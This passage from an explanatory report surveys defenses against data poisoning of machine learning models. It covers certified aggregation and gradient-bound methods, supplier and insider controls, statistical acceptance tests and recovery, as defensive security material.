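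If the attacker can only flip labels, the models can share much more information. Levine and Feizi's second method learns features from all the images without their labels, then trains each model on the labels from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the method reached 89.02% accuracy and guaranteed its predictions for half of the test images against 392 label flips. For MNIST 1s and 7s, a special version guaranteed all its correct predictions, which were 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. The method offers no guarantee if the attacker can also alter the images.

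*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives stronger guarantees than DPA by letting each sample contribute to several models according to a fixed plan. Under an unproved conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from small datasets. There may therefore be little room for better voting schemes, and better base models may help more than a better way of dividing the data, as the results with shared features suggest.

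### One prediction or overall accuracy

DPA guarantees individual predictions. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and guaranteed at a given amount of poison. It is a lower limit on accuracy after an attack, but often a very pessimistic one, because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the full amount of poison separately against each input.

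Suppose an attacker can overturn any one of 10,000 test predictions by inserting 200 samples. Certified accuracy at 200 insertions is then zero, even if no single set of 200 samples could overturn more than a few predictions. Likewise, the MNIST results don't mean that 449 poisoned images could make half of the predictions wrong.

The 2017 damage bound limits the average loss on test data instead. This is more relevant to an attack on overall accuracy, but it gives no guarantee for a particular input or a rare class, such as the level-crossing signs. Someone relying on a single diagnosis would want a guarantee for that prediction, while the operator of a spam filter might care more about the average.

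Some researchers calculate collective guarantees, which cover the effect of one set of poisoned samples on many predictions at once. These are less pessimistic but take more computation.

### Tracking every model that poison could produce

DPA replaces one model with hundreds or thousands. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), a method from Imperial College London and the Alan Turing Institute, instead analyses the training of a single model. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, calculate a range for every weight that is wide enough to include any value the poison could produce:

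1. Start with the model's initial weights, so each range contains a single value.
2. For each batch, calculate the lowest and highest gradient that every sample could have, given the current ranges.
3. Add the worst effect that up to n poisoned samples could have on the average gradient.
4. Move both ends of each range accordingly, and continue with the next batch.
5. After training, check whether an input would get the same class from every set of weights within the final ranges.

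If the attacker can replace samples with anything, a single gradient can be arbitrarily large and the ranges have no limits. AGT therefore clips every entry of each sample's gradient to between −κ and κ during training. With κ = 0.1 and a batch of 1,000, ten poisoned samples can contribute at most 10 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.001 to each entry of the average gradient in either direction.

Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction "certified stable" if no permitted poisoning can change it, and "certified correct" if it is also right. Both guarantees assume that the starting weights, sample order and training settings stay the same.

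AGT usually less than doubles the training time, but its ranges for the weights can be much too wide. It lets the attacker use a different worst set of n samples for each weight and each batch, which no real attacker could do. The excess width builds up at every step, so useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data. The ranges also tend to be too wide when there are more than two classes.

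The models in these tests were small, or learned only in their last layers:

- **Household electricity use.** A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons predicted a quantity. The limits on its error remained meaningful even when the attacker could slightly alter 10,000 samples.
- **Retinal scans.** A network with two convolutional layers learned to separate normal scans from abnormal ones. After earlier training, only its final layer learned from possibly poisoned data, in batches of 6,000. It took at least 600 wrong labels per batch for certified accuracy to fall to the level of the model before this extra training.
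- **Steering angles.** A larger network predicted how far to turn a car's wheel. Only the layers after its convolutional part learned from the possibly poisoned data, and the attacker could change only the labels, by small amounts.

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT and partition voting as defenses against label flips on MNIST, with each image reduced to 32 numbers. AGT took a few seconds, while training the 3,000 models for partition voting took about 20 hours. But partition voting gave stronger guarantees in every test.

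### Exact certification

Mixed-integer programming can remove the excess width from AGT's ranges. It describes the whole training process as a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes a sample and 0 if not. Sosnin and colleagues tried this on an SVM with ten weights and 128 training samples, where the attacker could flip one label. AGT's ranges had a total width of 339.7 and took about two seconds to calculate. The exact ranges had a total width of 15.3 and took 54 minutes.

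Even exact ranges treat the weights as independent of one another, so they can include combinations that no poison could produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids this by putting the data, the training and the test in one optimization problem, which a solver searches for the poison that causes the most test errors. Each solution it finds is a working attack, so the worst possible damage is at least that large. The solver also keeps lowering an upper limit on the damage, and when that limit equals the damage from the best attack found, the answer is exact. This gives a guarantee for overall accuracy on the chosen test set, because one set of poison has to cause all the errors.

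The models had a single linear layer. The training sets contained 80 flowers from two classes of Iris, 320 diabetes patients and 100 artificial points in two crescent-shaped classes. On the artificial points, the solver could prove within an hour which labels were the worst to flip, for up to five flips. For six or more, it gave a valid upper limit on the damage but couldn't show that any attack would reach it. AGT and similar methods couldn't guarantee any of the test predictions in these experiments because the training sets were too small.

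## Controls on staff, suppliers and finished models

Besides filtering the data and changing how a model learns, developers can restrict who may change the data, check what suppliers deliver and test the finished model. The right control depends on the attacker, and researchers have measured the effect of only a few of these controls.

| Attacker | Control | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Second labeller for a random sample | Arithmetic of spot checks |
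| Engineer or administrator | Separate write access, signed and logged dataset versions | Accepted security practice |
| Labelling firm or data seller | Independent test data, relabelling a sample | Statistics |
| Outside trainer | Independent test data, delivery of the training data, repeating part of the training | Statistics for the test, accepted practice for the rest |
| Buyer of an expired web domain | Comparing each file's fingerprint with the original | How the fingerprints work |
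| Users and website editors | Limits per contributor, delayed use of new data | Arithmetic for the limits, accepted practice for the delay |
| Anyone who controls a few data sources | Dropping whole sources that lower accuracy | Small simulations |

### Insiders

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that their work requires. In a draft outline for predictive AI systems, NIST (2026) extends this rule to AI agents and training programs. Each would have its own login and access only to specific datasets. In the street-sign example, annotators could submit labels only for their own queue, engineers could read the stored images but not change them, and administrators could run the machines but not edit the logs. NIST had not finished this guidance by October 2026, when the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed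 the January outline as the latest draft.

Someone still needs permission to change the data, so developers also need a record of every change. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one label in the file changes the code. A digital signature on the hash shows who approved that version. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommend an append-only record, which people can add to but not erase. Whoever changes the data signs the change. Such a record would expose deletions as well as changed labels. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and stops the run if the check fails.

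Stokes and England (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, propose using digital signatures to protect the training software, the finished model and the test set as well as the training data. This would cover attacks that leave the stored data intact, such as changing a loading script so that it swaps two classes. But a signature can't show that a label is correct. If an annotator labels a stop sign "speed limit", the signature on that label will still be valid.

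A second labeller can catch an annotator who mislabels data on purpose. Suppose honest annotators get 3% of labels wrong, a malicious one gets 10% wrong, and the second labeller makes no mistakes. If the second labeller relabels 200 random samples from each annotator without seeing the original labels, they will disagree with an honest annotator about 6 times and with the malicious one about 20 times. With only 50 samples, the expected numbers are 1.5 and 5, which are much harder to tell apart. The check fails if the two labellers collude, so the developer should pair them at random.

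### Suppliers

A customer's best protection is a test set that the supplier has neither seen nor labelled. Cyber agencies from eight countries similarly warn in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2026, that comparing a model's results with reference data is meaningless if someone has poisoned the reference data too. They also advise customers to keep outside data on an isolated system until the data passes automated tests, and to put audit rights in contracts.

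The NSA suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. The certificate may help the customer in a contract dispute, but it doesn't detect poison, since a malicious supplier could sign it falsely and an honest one could sign it without knowing about the poison. The customer learns more by relabelling a few hundred samples, although this finds only wrong labels, not altered features.

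A customer that outsources training can require the trainer to deliver the data, the code, the random seeds and the weights saved at regular intervals. The customer can then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. If the trainer secretly used other data in a tenth of the stretches, repeating 3 stretches chosen at random would catch this 27% of the time, and repeating 20 would catch it 88% of the time. Different hardware can produce slightly different weights from the same steps, so the customer has to allow for small differences, which a careful attacker might exploit. A trainer who poisons the data and then delivers that same data would pass this test, so the customer has to check the data as well.

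### Open collection

Hashes work well against attackers who buy expired domains and replace the images hosted there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) recommends that the makers of an image list publish a hash of each image, so that anyone who downloads the images can discard those that no longer match. This also discards images that a website has harmlessly resized or compressed. A looser check that accepts near-duplicates would keep them, but the paper warns that attackers might get past it. Neither check helps if an image was already poisoned when its hash was made.

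Freshly crawled pages have no earlier version to compare them with. The NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. It recommends copying Wikipedia pages in random order, or holding back edits until volunteers have had time to review them. The NSA acknowledges that reviewers may still miss subtle changes.

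A service that learns from user reports can limit how many it counts from each account. In the earlier spam example, 1,000 accounts sent 10,000 false reports a day, against 100,000 honest ones. If 80,000 people sent the honest reports and the service counts only one report per account per day, false reports fall from 10% of the honest total to 1.25%. The attacker could still get back to 10%, but would need 8,000 accounts instead of 1,000.

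Waiting before using new reports gives the service time to find and close fake accounts. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers who targeted Gmail and VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, exploited models that learned continuously from new samples. The delay achieves little if nobody checks the reports in the meantime, and it makes the filter slower to learn about new kinds of spam.

### Judging whole sources

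Records of where each sample came from also make filtering easier. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) groups samples by source, such as a sensor or a user account. The method then applies RONI's test to each group instead of each sample, and drops a group if a model trained without it is more accurate on a trusted set. This would catch the two poisoned points that RONI missed in the small SVM example, provided both came from one source. It is also faster, since 10,000 samples from 50 sensors need 50 comparisons instead of 10,000.

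A developer without a trusted dataset can hold back part of the collected data for testing, but a bad source may have poisoned that part too. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore remove a source's samples from the test data while judging that source. They demonstrated this with 200 clean points and 30 poisoned ones. With the poison left in the test data, dropping the bad source seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the method would have kept it. Once they removed the poison from the test data, dropping the source raised accuracy from 82% to 93%.

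Two sources can still protect each other. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, the same team simulated one source that moved the decision boundary and another that placed wrongly labelled points between the true boundary and the new one. Dropping the first source moved the boundary back, which turned the second source's points into errors. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so the first source looked honest. The method caught the second source, and the team recommends rechecking every cleared source whenever the method catches another. With 50 sources, rechecking could raise the number of comparisons from 50 to about 2,500.

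The team also tested the method against two published attacks on SVMs, where it generally did better than an improved version of RONI. However, each device in the tests sent either only poisoned data or only clean data. A source that mixes a little poison with mostly good data would be harder to catch, because dropping it would also remove useful samples.

### What an acceptance test can detect

An acceptance test estimates accuracy from a limited number of samples. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n samples, the standard error is

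√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose a customer expects 95% accuracy and sets the test's pass mark so that a model with a true accuracy of 95% fails only 5% of the time. The table shows how often the test would reject a model with a true accuracy of 94%.

| Test samples | Standard error in points | Pass mark | Chance of rejecting the 94% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 93.9% | 43% |
| 4,000 | 0.3 | 94.4% | 88% |
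| 10,000 | 0.2 | 94.6% | Over 99% |

With 1,000 samples, the test would miss a one-point loss more often than it caught it.

A customer with an older model can get more information from a small test set by running the old and new models on the same samples and looking only at those that exactly one model gets right. Suppose there are 30 such samples out of 1,000, and the old model gets 20 of them right and the new model 10. The new model's accuracy is then one point lower. If the two models were equally good, the old one would get at least 20 of the 30 right only about 5% of the time. Accuracy also varies between training runs without poisoning, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that variation, so the customer may need to train several models to measure it.

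The NSA suggests that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely to be an attack, while a gradual one is more likely to be drift, the natural change in inputs over time. An attacker can exploit this by working slowly. If accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points at each weekly retraining, a comparison with the previous week's model would probably miss it, but the loss would reach about 10 points in a year. Developers should also compare each new model with a much older one.

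### Why each class needs its own result

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, weighted by each class's share of the test set. A class that makes up 3% of the test set can contribute at most 3 percentage points. If every class starts at 95% and this one falls to zero, overall accuracy drops by 0.03 × 95, or 2.85 points, to 92.15%.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested such an attack on a neural network that identifies vehicles from recordings of Melbourne traffic. Trucks made up 2.7% of about 9,600 recordings. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which was 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks in the training set. The network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

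The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from these figures. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 2.5 points unless the network improved on other vehicles. Dahme doesn't give the clean network's accuracy on trucks, so it may have recognised few of them. Dahme also reports a result for 192 relabelled trucks, but the training set contained only about 182. The 3-point limit follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the experiment.

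Monitoring overall accuracy can reveal some attacks on rare classes, although Dahme concludes that it can't. A model whose accuracy fell from 95% to 92.15% would fail the 1,000-sample test about 98% of the time. But the test wouldn't show which class had failed, and it would usually miss a collapse in accuracy on a class that makes up 1% of the data, like the level-crossing signs.

Testing each class separately requires enough samples of the rare classes, and a random test set may contain too few. A random test set of 1,000 contains about 30 samples of a 3% class. That is enough to notice a complete failure, but if the model gets 90% of the class right, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 5.5 percentage points. With 500 samples of the class, it is 1.3 points. A developer can collect 500 samples of every class and calculate overall accuracy by weighting each class's result by how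 common the class is.

Testing many classes also produces false alarms. If each of 43 traffic signs has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, at least one will fail in 89% of tests. The developer can retest any class that fails on new samples before rejecting the model. A model can also pass on a class overall but fail on some of its images, such as stop signs photographed at night, so the test should also cover important conditions.

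### Recovery

The fastest remedy is to go back to an earlier model. This works if the developer saved one from before the attack and knows which data it learned from. The older model has learned nothing from newer data, so a spam filter would again miss the newest kinds of spam. If the developer later retrains on the same stored data, the damage will return.

To repair a poisoned model permanently, the developer must find the poisoned samples and retrain without them. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes a method that starts with a misclassified input and looks for the training samples responsible. Records of where the data came from can then help identify the source. The method suits backdoors and targeted attacks better than a general loss of accuracy, because even a clean model makes some mistakes, so a single error does not prove an attack. If the developer suspects a particular supplier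 or group of accounts, it may be simpler to retrain without all of their data and compare the two models on a trusted test set.

Removing most of the poisoned images may restore little accuracy, because the first few can cause most of the accuracy loss. If an attacker used gradient cancelling to add 10 poisoned images per 100 clean ones to ResNet-18's training set, a developer who removed seven of every ten poisoned images might regain less than three percentage points of accuracy.

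Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen samples without retraining the whole model. This is easy and exact for SpamBayes, since subtracting an attack email's words from the counts gives the same filter as never having trained on it. With partition voting, the developer has to retrain only the models whose part of the data contained poison. An ordinary neural network is much harder to repair. Poisoned samples change the weights that later training steps start from, so subtracting the poisoned samples' direct updates doesn't recover the clean weights.

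Hershkovitz calls unlearning and other repairs to trained models "immature and costly", but this is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. To measure how much accuracy unlearning restores, a developer would have to compare the repaired network with one retrained on clean data, and unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. Even perfect unlearning would need a list of the poisoned samples, and it could not replace clean samples that an insider had deleted. The developer would need an earlier copy of the data to recover those.
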